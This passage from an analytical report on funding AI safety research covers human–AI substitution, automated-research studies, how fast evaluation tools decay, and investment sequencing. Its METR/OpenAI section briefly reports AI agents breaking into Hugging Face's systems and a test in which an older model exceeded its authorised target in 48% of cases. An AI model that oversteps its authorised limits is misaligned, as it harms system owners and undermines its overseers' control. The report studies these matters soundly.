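where $L$ is the number of human researchers, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Tadepalli sets $\sigma$ at 0.61. At that value, the limit is about six times what the people could produce alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and over 360 times if it can do 90%. With an elasticity of zero, the limits would be 2 and 10 times. The limit is always proportional to $L$, so once AI labour is plentiful, twice as many people can produce twice as much. This is a strong reason to train people, provided they can do the tasks that AI can't.

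But the 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy that draws on evidence about how easily machines replace workers in general. Tadepalli tries only values below 1, from 0 to 0.83, so Tadepalli's model assumes that the tasks are complements and provides no evidence that they are. It also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. Learning how fast AI becomes cheaper to run on a given task would remove 45%. The elasticity still matters to funders because it has a large effect on how much a given number of people can produce before any such acceleration.

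### Adding or multiplying human and AI effort

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online post, describes two simpler models of how people and AI might share safety research. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain amount of work, people do some of it, AI does more, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI and judge its results, so the better they understand the problem, the more they get out of each unit of AI effort.

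Suppose people contribute 10 units of effort a year and AI contributes 90, later rising to 990. The table shows how much more research gets done if a training programme doubles the human contribution to 20.

| How the two kinds of effort combine | Gain when AI contributes 90 | Gain when AI contributes 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 10% | 1% |
| Multiplied, with diminishing returns (elasticity 1) | 41% | 41% |
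| Poor substitutes (elasticity 0.5) | 82% | 98% |
| Multiplied directly | 100% | 100% |

In the additive picture, a student who starts a four-year course now may graduate when human effort adds little, so a funder should pay people who can already do research and save the rest of the money to buy AI labour. In the multiplicative picture, training becomes more valuable as AI improves. According to the post, expertise built today will be worth ten times as much once AI does most of the work. The figure is illustrative and holds only if AI does not also learn to direct research.

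One reader doubted that expert supervision would be the bottleneck for long. The reader thought that people who want AI to solve a particular safety problem would help more by developing ways to oversee AI, such as monitoring its reasoning, than by studying the problem itself. Companies could then use stronger models without adding risk, which would benefit people working on any problem. The post's author replied that nobody can measure the risk well enough to know whether it has stayed the same. Even if the reader is right about oversight tools, training more experts can still be worthwhile. In the multiplicative picture, a tool that lets each expert direct twice as much AI work is worth as much as doubling the number of experts, and doing both would quadruple the work they can direct.

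Another reader suggested that a language model multiplies its user's competence, which can be negative. This reader found such models useful only for questions they could almost answer already, because they could then recognise a convincing wrong answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a similar concern about whole research programmes. Because many safety questions are hard to judge, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. A company could then wrongly become confident that its model is safe, and more compute would produce more research that people shouldn't trust.

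### One AI model, two kinds of research

Two studies from August 2026 show how far AI could replace researchers at the time. Their results differed widely, but both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so differences between models don't explain the gap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* asked it to fix known faults in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave it the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published.

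| | Fixing known faults | Answering open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce ten faults, each in a small open-weight model | Write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, on each of two questions |
| Time and resources | Up to 48 hours per fault, with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU per method | Six days and $3,000 of model credits per paper, plus GPU credits |
| Measure of success | Benchmark scores, then a benchmark the agents had not seen and simulated conversations | Reviews by the original papers' authors |
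| Supplied by people | The list of faults, the benchmarks, earlier publications and the rules | The questions, the budgets and the final reviews |
| Result | Improvement on all ten | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections |

The agents that worked on known faults were cheap. For the seven faults with ideas from human researchers, they overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, would cost roughly $130 excluding GPUs, while the study paid each human researcher $150 an hour. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers had one attempt and no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

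Human ideas didn't help as a starting point either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. Researchers may still have contributed through the survey of published methods that all the agents read first. Without the survey, agents working on sycophancy closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, although this compares only one run of each kind. Nearly all of the agents' methods for sycophancy also built on a single earlier approach. The agents needed several good benchmarks too, because the improvement from optimising for just one didn't carry over to new tests.

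In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the trial used the same kind of audit both to choose the data and to measure the result, and it covered only the ten faults.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all of the engineering. They repaired crashed GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the collaborators, because nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected errors the agents couldn't resolve.

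Their research judgement was much worse. One paper was about the "personas" that language models take on and how well people can control them. The agent planned to explore the question for 42 hours, but settled on an approach after five. The other paper needed a way to detect when a model's data no longer resemble the data it learned from. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no internal signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed serious problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

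More compute probably wouldn't have saved these papers, because each agent left more than half of its model credits unspent. These agents lacked a reliable way to tell whether they were making progress, while the agents working on known faults had benchmarks for this. So compute seems to replace a lot of staff time where a good benchmark exists, and much less where none does. Staff use their judgement to build a benchmark, which AI agents can then use thousands of times. But staff still have to revise benchmarks as models improve and build new ones for new faults.

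This comparison is imperfect because an original paper is a harder goal than a better score, and many human researchers would fail to write one in six days. Kirgis and colleagues also tested only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one experiment, but newer models could do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

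### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The clearest evidence from before AI on the roles of people and equipment in research comes from Waldinger (2016). *Bombs, brains, and science* compares the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with the destruction of buildings and other physical capital by bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of the scientists lowered scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of the physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. Waldinger also found that dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing other scientists.

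These figures show how much each loss hurt and for how long. They aren't elasticities of substitution, because they don't measure how far the remaining scientists could make up for missing buildings. They are more useful as evidence on lead times, since universities could rebuild a laboratory sooner than they could replace the people who had worked in it. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) note in *The returns to physical capital* that basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy, which they see as consistent with the recovery Waldinger found. GPUs are similarly easy to rent, but model access is harder to get.

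The fourfold gap is a poor guide to safety budgets for two reasons. First, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that deep-learning research is unusually capital-intensive, so losing a tenth of its compute could hurt far more than losing a tenth of a wartime laboratory. Second, Waldinger measured the loss of established scientists, so a field that takes on 10% more beginners shouldn't expect a gain of the same size.

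### Getting an estimate for safety research

No one seems to have published an estimate of the elasticity for safety research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways for AI companies to improve estimates for their own work, and safety funders could use the same methods. The most reliable method would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, but this is expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

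Doubling one input is too small a change to reveal much about the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, doubling one of two balanced inputs raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 47% if it is 2.58. Few managers could estimate their progress that precisely. If they imagined ten times as much of one input, their answers would range from 1.8 to 4.6 times their present output across the same elasticities, a difference they might notice.

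It may be better still to ask research teams what they would have achieved last year with a tenth of their compute, or a tenth of their staff, because many have worked through real shortages. A funder should ask this separately for projects with and without a trusted benchmark. Averaging the two groups would probably overstate how well compute can replace staff in projects without a trusted benchmark, where people still have to decide what counts as success.

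## What becomes of tools that arrive before their users

Where one input can't easily replace another, a finished test suite produces almost nothing until a team arrives to run it. The delay does little harm if the suite is still as good as it was on the day the engineers finished it. It does a lot of harm if AI developers have released three better models in the meantime. People who disagree about building tools early often have different outcomes in mind:

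- The tool waits and keeps its value, as a record of failed experiments would.
- It becomes outdated, because models or methods have changed.
- It works as intended but proves unsuited to the people who eventually need it.
- It helps to attract and train its users, so they arrive sooner than they would have without it.

An outdated tool and an unsuitable one look the same to a funder, because nobody uses either. Engineers can update the outdated tool, but someone should have talked to the unsuitable tool's future users before it was built.

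### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a tool loses value at a steady rate, and let its half-life $H$ be the number of months in which it loses half. After a wait of $L$ months, the share of its value that remains is

$$\frac{V(L)}{V(0)} = 2^{-L/H}$$

A tool loses half its value during a 12-month wait for users if the half-life of its value is 12 months, and 13% if the half-life is 60 months. The table shows the share that remains after other waits.

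| Half-life | 6-month wait | 12-month wait | 24-month wait | 48-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 60 months | 93% | 87% | 76% | 57% |

If a tool's value decays at a steady rate, a delay reduces its total lifetime use by the same share as its current value. A tool with a 12-month half-life gives the equivalent of about 17 months at full value if a team uses it from the first day, and about nine months if the team waits a year.

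Nobody seems to have measured half-lives for safety tools. Cook and Corlouer guess that safety research loses 3% of its value a year, which implies a half-life of about 23 years. At that rate, waiting would lose almost no value, but the test suites described below lasted less than two years.

Some tools lose their value more abruptly than the formula assumes. A test that models can't yet pass may stay fully useful for a year, then become useless within a few months once they can pass it. If it stays useful for 14 months, a team that arrives after 12 gets two months of use, or 14% of the total, and a team that arrives after 15 gets none.

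Maintenance can lengthen the half-life of a tool's value. In an invented example, a $500,000 tool waits a year for its users. With a 12-month half-life, it loses $250,000 of its value. If maintenance at $10,000 a month raises the half-life to 60 months, the tool loses only about $65,000. The maintenance costs $120,000, so the funder saves about $65,000 overall. It would have saved more by starting the tool a year later, if it had known when the users would come.

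A tool can also shorten its own wait by drawing in users. If a tool with a 12-month half-life draws in users after one year instead of two, it keeps half of its value instead of a quarter.

### Money already spent

Only future costs and benefits should count when a funder decides what to do with a tool it has paid for but nobody uses yet. The funder may feel obliged to get something out of the tool, but this is a mistake, because the money is gone whatever the funder does next.

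Suppose a foundation has spent $300,000 on a grader for deception tests and needs another $100,000 to finish it. If a new model has made the grader worth only $60,000 to its users, the foundation should stop. If the grader would be worth $150,000, the foundation should finish it. Had it known at the start that the project would cost $400,000 and be worth $150,000, it would have been right to refuse, but the first $300,000 is already spent.

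The same applies to using a finished tool. A team that has its own expensive grader should switch to a free one that works better. A funder shouldn't train ten people in a method mainly because it already owns the software, since the training would take up their time as well.

Past spending can still help predict future spending. If the first $300,000 paid for half the work the engineers had promised, their estimate of $100,000 for the rest is probably too low. Stopping can also mean losing a good engineer or breaking a promise to another team, and both belong in the calculation because they lie in the future.

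### Three tests that models outgrew

The evaluator METR uses a suite of tasks, mostly in software, to measure how long a task AI models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR published the first version in March 2025, with 170 tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

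The enlargement lowered the upper end of the uncertainty range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Because horizons were doubling about every four months, this cut the upward uncertainty from nearly nine months of progress to about five.

It didn't help for long. The next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's range for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends of that range are about 15 months of progress apart. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered some of them by 20%. The mistake had affected older models less, because the results depend more on statistical choices as models approach the limit of the suite. By August, METR considered any measurement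 above 16 hours unreliable.

A simple calculation shows why such a suite has a short life. If models can now do tasks of length $t$, the longest tasks that the suite measures reliably take $T$, and horizons double every $D$ months, models reach the limit after

$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{T}{t}\right)$$

months. With one-hour tasks now, a 16-hour limit and a four-month doubling time, that is 16 months, close to what happened. Four more months of life require tasks twice as long. If METR has to pay skilled people to do each task, the cost of timing it doubles too, so upkeep gets more expensive the longer the trend continues. METR had human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks in January and used estimates for the rest.

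In November 2026, METR staff published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length still doubles every 3.6 months. If this second-hand report is right, even a suite that could reliably measure tasks of four working weeks would be useful for only about seven months.

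SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real software projects that OpenAI published in August 2024 and abandoned in February 2026. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and that many of the problems it checked had tests that rejected correct answers. The training exposure made the tool outdated, but the faulty tests had been there from the start. They mattered less while models were weak. If 10% of problems have faulty tests and a model fails 80% of the set, faulty tests explain at most an eighth of its failures. If the model fails only 12%, they may explain up to five-sixths.

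FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was released in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in September 2026, scored 98% on it. If a researcher had started a two-year project when the test appeared, planning to use it to track the best models, it would have stopped being useful for that after 14 months.

All three mainly measure capability, and safety tests may become outdated at a different rate. The same OpenAI announcement describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI built it after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. An older model without its usual safeguards went beyond the target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Once a model scores zero, the test can't measure further improvement, and the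 score doesn't establish that the model behaves as well elsewhere. The test took at most about two months to build once the failure was known, which suggests that funders gain little by guessing at such tests years ahead.

### Tests that suit someone else

Many people used results from METR's original suite to predict when AI would automate whole jobs, but its tasks were a poor sample of those jobs, and longer tasks would not have fixed that. METR (2026) itself warned that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those on the original suite, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

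In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam objects more broadly that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's internal figures, in which the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Those figures come from one company and may reflect which tasks its employees chose to hand over. But they address the question many readers of the chart wanted answered, and the test suite was poorly suited to that question even before it became outdated.

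METR's November update gives some reason not to put off all test-building in the hope that AI will soon do it cheaply. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting.

### Software that outlasts the questions

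METR replaced tasks and corrected its statistics but kept its basic procedure of comparing how models perform with how long the tasks take people. The software that runs the tasks can also stay in use after the tasks are replaced. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, sends tasks to a model, lets the model use other programs, records what it does and scores the result. A team that wants to test for something new can write new tasks and keep most of the framework.

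The institute released Inspect in 2024. PulseAugur's *METR updates AI time horizon estimates with new tasks and infrastructure*, a machine-written news summary, reports that METR moved its evaluations to Inspect in January 2026. METR confirms that it changed its infrastructure then, and says this explains only a relatively small part of the change in its results. So a major evaluator adopted the framework more than a year after its release and could keep measuring much the same thing. METR also gave up its previous infrastructure, which shows that general software can lose its users to other general software.

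One large user is weak evidence. Figures on how many safety teams use Inspect, and how many months of work it saved them, would be more useful, but they are hard to find.

The evidence for open interpretability libraries is weaker still. TransformerLens, for example, lets researchers read and alter what happens inside open-weight language models. Such a library doesn't depend on any one experiment, but volunteers or paid engineers have to keep adding support for new models because developers keep changing how they build them. Download counts can't measure how much research a library made possible, because they include automatic installations and people who tried it once.

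The eventual users may also be AI agents instead of people. *Automating AI Safety* describes tests in which agents misunderstood niche safety packages. A library that suits an experienced researcher may therefore need better documentation, which is fairly cheap to add, before an agent can use it.

### Hospital equipment out of service

Medicine has a longer record of tools reaching places that lack the people and parts to run them. Hospital inventories taken in sixteen countries between 1986 and 2010 cover 112,040 pieces of equipment. In the developing countries among them, 38.3% of the equipment was out of service, far below the figures of up to 96% that some publications had given.

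The main causes were lack of training, poor management of the equipment, and missing infrastructure or parts. Hospitals rarely followed maintenance schedules and often had no manuals. In a separate study of about 3,000 broken pieces of equipment, volunteers got 66% working again using local materials, for less than $50 each. If that rate held for the equipment in the inventories, repairs would reduce the share out of service from 38% to about 13%. But the volunteers were better trained than most local technicians, so even these cheap repairs required skills that were scarce locally.

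*Medical imaging in the global public health* (Malkin and Teninty, 2014) states that maintaining and repairing imaging equipment generally costs more than buying it, and that nearly half of all donated X-ray equipment is out of service. If a hospital is given a $100,000 machine that will need $120,000 of upkeep, the gift covers less than half of the total cost.

Some equipment was unsuitable for its new owners from the start. *Donated medical equipment inappropriate for developing countries, report shows* (Noble, 2012) describes a report by Imperial College London researchers on medical technology in poorer countries. Companies develop almost all of this technology in rich countries, and much of it is inappropriate elsewhere. A machine may need steady electricity or purified water that the hospital doesn't have, which the donor could have discovered before shipping it.

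These figures are better evidence about the effects of neglecting upkeep than about the effects of arriving early, because the inventories don't separate donated equipment from equipment that hospitals bought, and a machine that is broken today may have worked for ten years. Unlike hospital equipment, software needs no spare parts, and its makers can repair every copy at once. But someone still has to make the repair, and a grant that ends when the tool is finished leaves nobody to do it.

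### A games sensor in the laboratory

Microsoft's Kinect attracted users nobody had planned for. Microsoft launched it in November 2010 as a games console add-on that let players control games by moving their bodies. It recorded movement in three dimensions and did much of the processing that motion-sensing researchers had been writing their own software to do. It cost $150, while earlier three-dimensional cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000.

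At first, Microsoft's Kinect sensor worked only with the Xbox console. Adafruit, a maker of electronics kits, offered a prize for software that would connect it to other devices, and doubled the prize to $2,000 when Microsoft objected. A Spanish student won within a week of the launch. The winning software let researchers use a sensor that had cost Microsoft far more than the prize to develop.

*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) compared researchers who worked on motion sensing with similar researchers who didn't, from four years before the launch to four years after. People already in the field published 9% more papers than they otherwise would have. People who entered it after the launch published 65% more, or 36% more excluding their motion-sensing papers. The gains appeared in the first year. Weighting papers by citations gave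 similar results, so the gains didn't come from publishing more poor papers.

The 65% is probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers by their publications on motion sensing after the launch. People who published more papers in those years were more likely to have at least one on motion sensing, so the group probably contains too many people whose output was rising anyway. Researchers who took up a new device may also have been more ambitious than those who didn't.

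The number of new entrants doesn't have this problem. In a large database of engineering and computer science papers, the share of first-time authors who started with work on motion sensing rose from 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014. Some might have come anyway as interest in motion sensing grew, but this is good evidence that a cheap tool can draw people into a field when it removes the need for a skill they lack.

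The Kinect replaced specialist programming, but it didn't help researchers decide which projects were worth doing. A safety tool could similarly help machine-learning engineers who want to test models for deception but don't know how to build a sealed test environment. It would do less for beginners who can already use the software and are waiting for a supervisor.

Researchers also depended on Microsoft to keep making the Kinect. Kipp notes in *Azure Kinect* that the device never became a mainstream games controller, although researchers used it widely, and that Microsoft ended production in 2017. Microsoft released a new version two years later. Safety researchers take a similar risk when they rely on a company's free credits or on access to one of its models.

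### Slow returns from electricity and computers

The Kinect was useful to researchers almost at once because they had to change very little else. Technologies that require people to reorganise their work take much longer to produce benefits. In a chapter on AI and productivity, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson give the example of electric power in American factories. In 1919, about thirty years after modern electricity supply began to spread, at least half of the factories still had no electricity. Early adopters mostly replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The biggest gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of materials.

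Computers followed a similar pattern over a shorter period. When a firm invested in information technology, the productivity gains were small after one year and peaked after about seven. Firms that install large planning systems almost always spend several times as much on training and new procedures as on the hardware and software. Many of these attempts fail, and established firms have particular trouble because they are so good at the old way of working.

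A tool with a 12-month half-life would lose over 99% of its value in seven years. Safety teams are small and should adapt faster than large firms, as the researchers who took up the Kinect did. But the same spending pattern probably applies to them. If a funder pays $200,000 for a new evaluation platform and nothing for the months in which researchers learn to use it, the researchers have to take that time from their own projects.

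*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how such investment distorts measured productivity. While a firm trains its workers and redesigns its procedures, it uses people and money without producing anything that official statistics include, so its measured productivity is too low. Later, the training raises output, but the statistics omit the training as an input, so measured productivity growth is too high. With a correction for computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

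A funder who judges a tool by the papers published in its first year would make the same error. Suppose three of a team's ten researchers spend that year learning a new framework and rewriting old experiments for it. The team publishes seven papers instead of ten, so the grant looks like a failure, even though those three researchers are now ready to use the framework.

Funders could use this argument to excuse almost any disappointing tool, so it needs a check. In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hidden investment did not explain the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004, because the corrected figures also showed a slowdown. A funder can similarly check whether the team is making the hidden investment. If nobody has spent any time learning the tool after six months, later gains are unlikely.

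### Which tools are worth buying early

A tool's early arrival has a cost that a funder can estimate. Let $V$ be its value to users who are ready for it, $p$ the chance that it will suit the users who eventually come, and $m$ the monthly cost of upkeep. The cost of arriving $L$ months early is then

$$V\left(1 - p\,2^{-L/H}\right) + mL$$

In an example with invented inputs, two tools are each worth $1 million to users who will arrive in 18 months, and each has an 80% chance of suiting them. One is a general framework that loses half its value every 60 months and needs $5,000 a month of upkeep. The other is a test suite for one generation of models, which loses half its value every 12 months and needs no upkeep. Arriving early costs about $440,000 for the framework and $717,000 for the suite. A funder would accept either cost only if having the tool late would be worse.

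The example also shows which feature of each tool to improve. If the funder found a team that had agreed to use the suite, $p$ would rise to 1, but the cost would fall by only $71,000 because most of the loss comes from ageing. Making the suite general enough to raise its half-life to 60 months would save $367,000. For the framework, a known user would save $162,000, more than free upkeep would.

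Generality therefore matters most for tests. A grant can encourage it by funding the parts that age quickly separately from the rest, for instance by paying for the software and scoring procedure now and most of the questions later. Upkeep also deserves a budget and a named person from the start, because even a well-made, well-staffed tool can become steadily more expensive to keep useful, as the METR suite did.

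A known user is the best protection against building an unsuitable tool. The Kinect succeeded as a research tool without one, but gamers had already paid for it, and nobody studies the many gadgets that researchers ignored. A safety foundation that pays the full cost of a tool should want at least one team to say how it would use the tool, and preferably to try an unfinished version.

Building a tool can also be worthwhile for what the builders learn, even if the tool doesn't last. Some safety researchers defend experiments on today's models for this reason. They expect researchers' time to be extremely scarce when a dangerous model first appears, so months of work now could be justified if they save days then. The experiments leave behind reusable software, a rough idea of which methods to try first and knowledge of who is good at what. METR's staff could extend their suite twice partly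 because they had built the first version.

Critics reply that people also learn the wrong lessons. If a test on a weak model poorly represents the real danger, researchers may become confident in a method that later fails, which would be worse than having no result. This risk is smaller for practical lessons, such as how to seal a test environment or how long a skilled person takes to check a result, than for conclusions about whether a model is safe. So a funder can count the practical lessons as a return on an early tool if the people who learned them are likely to stay in the field.

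## Choosing the order of investment

Safety funders can expand tools, staff, compute and model access together, or start with one and expect the others to follow. Economists debated a similar choice in the 1940s and 1950s, when they disagreed about how a poor country should industrialise. Some wanted to build many industries at once, because each would provide customers for the others. Others wanted to push a few industries ahead and let the resulting shortages attract investment in the rest.

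### Balanced and unbalanced growth

Rosenstein-Rodan (1943), in *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, argued for building many industries at once. He imagined a shoe factory that hires 20,000 underemployed farm workers. They spend only a little of their extra wages on shoes, so the factory can't sell enough. If a million workers instead go into industries that together make most of what workers buy, each industry's wages help pay for the others' products. He therefore wanted one large trust to plan the region's new industries as if they were a single firm.

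Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, turned this idea into a formal model. In their model, every sector can profit from industrialising if all of them do it, even when none could break even alone. An economy can therefore stay poor although a better outcome is available, and the "big push" moves it to that outcome.

Albert Hirschman, who advised the Colombian government in the 1950s, thought that countries could industrialise one step at a time. In *A Dissenter's Confession*, he recalls the sequences he found in Colombia. For example, imports of a consumer good would grow until the good was worth making locally, and the new factory would then need local suppliers. He believed that poor countries had resources and abilities that were hidden, scattered or badly used, and that shortages pushed people to find them.

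In safety work, the argument for unbalanced growth depends on whether anyone can respond to the shortages it creates. Researchers who are short of compute can usually rent some, but finding experienced researchers to use a test suite may take years. Only the developer can relieve a shortage of model access, and it may have little reason to do so. The argument therefore favours funding people first, provided that model access is already available or a developer has agreed to give it.

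Rosenstein-Rodan also replied to people who wanted to build railways, roads and power stations first and expected the rest to follow automatically. He agreed where poor transport was clearly holding back the economy, as in China. But Eastern Europe had no comparable shortage of railways, and planners needed some idea of the future economy to know where to build more. Funders considering a large software platform for safety research should likewise ask whether the lack of it is holding teams up now and whether anyone knows which experiments it will have to run.

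Hirschman accepted that planners could overdo unbalanced growth, "with dire consequences", and that nobody could know the right amount in advance. He also warned that people who expect such a policy may act in ways that neutralise it. For example, a developer that expects foundations to pay for evaluators' compute has less reason to offer any.

The two schools may have been closer in practice than in theory. Alacevich (2011) argues in *Early Development Economics Debates Revisited* that the usual account of a fierce fight between them leaves out how development economists worked in the field. A safety funder can also combine the two approaches, because having all the inputs ready at the same time requires funding the ones that take longest to produce first.

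### When different people control the inputs

A funder may control the money for tools, while a developer controls access and a training programme controls the supply of researchers. Each may wait for the others. Suppose each has to spend $1 million and gets a benefit worth $2 million if all three invest, but nothing otherwise. Investing is worthwhile only if the chance that both of the others will invest is at least 50%. If each party thinks each of the others is 70% likely to invest, independently, that chance is 49%. All three therefore hold back, although each would have gained $1 million if they had all invested.

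If the funder makes a binding commitment, the developer and the programme each need only the other to invest. Each puts the chance of that at 70%, so both go ahead. The funder could also make its promise conditional, for instance by agreeing to pay for the tools once the developer has granted access in writing and the programme has enrolled its students. If all three make promises of this kind, nobody risks being the only one to invest. The conditions have to be precise, though, because a vague promise does little for the people who rely on it, as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute showed.

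An employer who pays for training may also lose the worker to another firm, a problem Rosenstein-Rodan summed up as "no mortgages on workers". Suppose it costs $150,000 to train a researcher who will then do work worth $250,000. She has a 40% chance of staying with the group that trained her, a 30% chance of moving to another safety group and a 30% chance of leaving the field. The group won't pay for her training because it can expect only $100,000 of work in return, but a foundation that cares about the whole field should, because the field can expect $175,000.

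A single owner can sometimes solve such problems. Rosenstein-Rodan repeats an example of a proposed Tube line that would not have earned enough from fares. Another company bought the land and houses along the route, and the rise in their value more than made up for the poor return on the railway. A state could try to coordinate a whole economy in the same way, but Morck (2011), in *Finance and Governance in Developing Economies*, thinks this would suffer from the usual failures of government. Morck suggests a large business group with firms in many sectors may do better, because its controlling shareholder profits from making them work together.

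An AI company resembles such a group because it has its own models, chips and researchers. But it earns its money by selling AI, so it has less reason to coordinate these inputs for safety research than for its products. OpenAI had all the necessary inputs, yet its safety team still ran short of compute.

Outside the companies, coordination is only partial. AISI, the UK institute behind the Alignment Project, lists public research bodies, philanthropic funders, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the project's backers. Between them, these backers have money, compute and models, but the project doesn't advertise any special model access. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, in which several foundations committed money to one safety research organisation during 2025. Joint funding makes the organisation less dependent on any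 one donor, but it still has to find staff and negotiate model access itself.

### Finding the binding input

Hirschman would probably have distrusted any detailed method for ordering safety grants. The World Bank expected him to draw up a national plan for Colombia from rough estimates of savings and output, and he thought such a plan was one of the things the country needed least. The four steps below also rely on rough estimates, and their figures are illustrative. The steps are most useful for finding which guesses would change a decision.

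The first step is to compare how much each input would add per dollar. Suppose a safety group makes the following estimates for its next purchase.

| Purchase | Cost | Lead time | Extra findings a year, once in use | Extra findings within three years, per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | $500,000 | 6 months | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Training two researchers | $800,000 | 18 months | 2 | 3.8 |
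| Meeting a developer's conditions for access | $300,000 | 4 months | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| Compute | $1 million | 2 months | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Researchers and compute together | $1.8 million | 18 months | 7.2 | 6.0 |

Each year, training produces more findings per dollar than access does (2.5 per $1 million, compared with 2). But access is ready 14 months sooner, so it produces more within three years. If nothing else changed, training would take about six years to catch up. So two funders who accept every estimate in the first four columns could still make different purchases if one expects powerful AI in three years and the other in fifteen.

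Compute is the worst single purchase in the table, so a funder who ranked single purchases and worked down the list would buy it last. But researchers and compute are the best pair. Buying both would add 7.2 findings a year, while the gains from buying each alone sum to only 2.5. Four inputs make only six pairs, so asking about each pair takes little extra work.

These estimates have to come from people who run projects, and they tend to overrate whatever input they were recently short of. A funder can check an estimate by asking what the group did when it last received more of that input. The funder should also repeat the comparison after each large purchase.

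### Scheduling backwards

The second step is to count back from the project's start date, as with the deception study planned for 2031. With lead times of 18 months for staff, 6 for tools, 4 for access and 2 for compute, the project can begin in month 18 at the earliest. To meet that date, the funder should start on staff in month 0, tools in month 12, access in month 14 and compute in month 16.

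This assumes that the four inputs can be prepared separately, but often they can't. The table shows the month in which to start each input when one has to wait for another.

| Situation | Staff | Tools | Access | Compute | Project begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs are independent | 0 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| The new staff build the tools | 0 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| The new staff build the tools, and the developer discusses access only once the tools work | 0 | 18 | 24 | 26 | 28 |

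In the second row, the inputs come in the same order but the project begins six months later. The funder should also delay access and compute by six months, except for the small amount of compute the staff need to test their software. In the third row, the delay is ten months. A developer could plausibly insist on this order after an incident like the one that led Anthropic to pause outside evaluations.

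The funder could get back to month 18 in two ways. One is to hire an experienced engineer to build the tools while the researchers are still in training. If it takes three months to find her, the search has to start in month 9. Her tools may not suit researchers she has never met, so some of the researchers should try early versions. The other is to have the researchers build the tools themselves in the last six months of their training. They would then know the software well, but somebody senior would have to supervise them and check it, and senior people are scarce.

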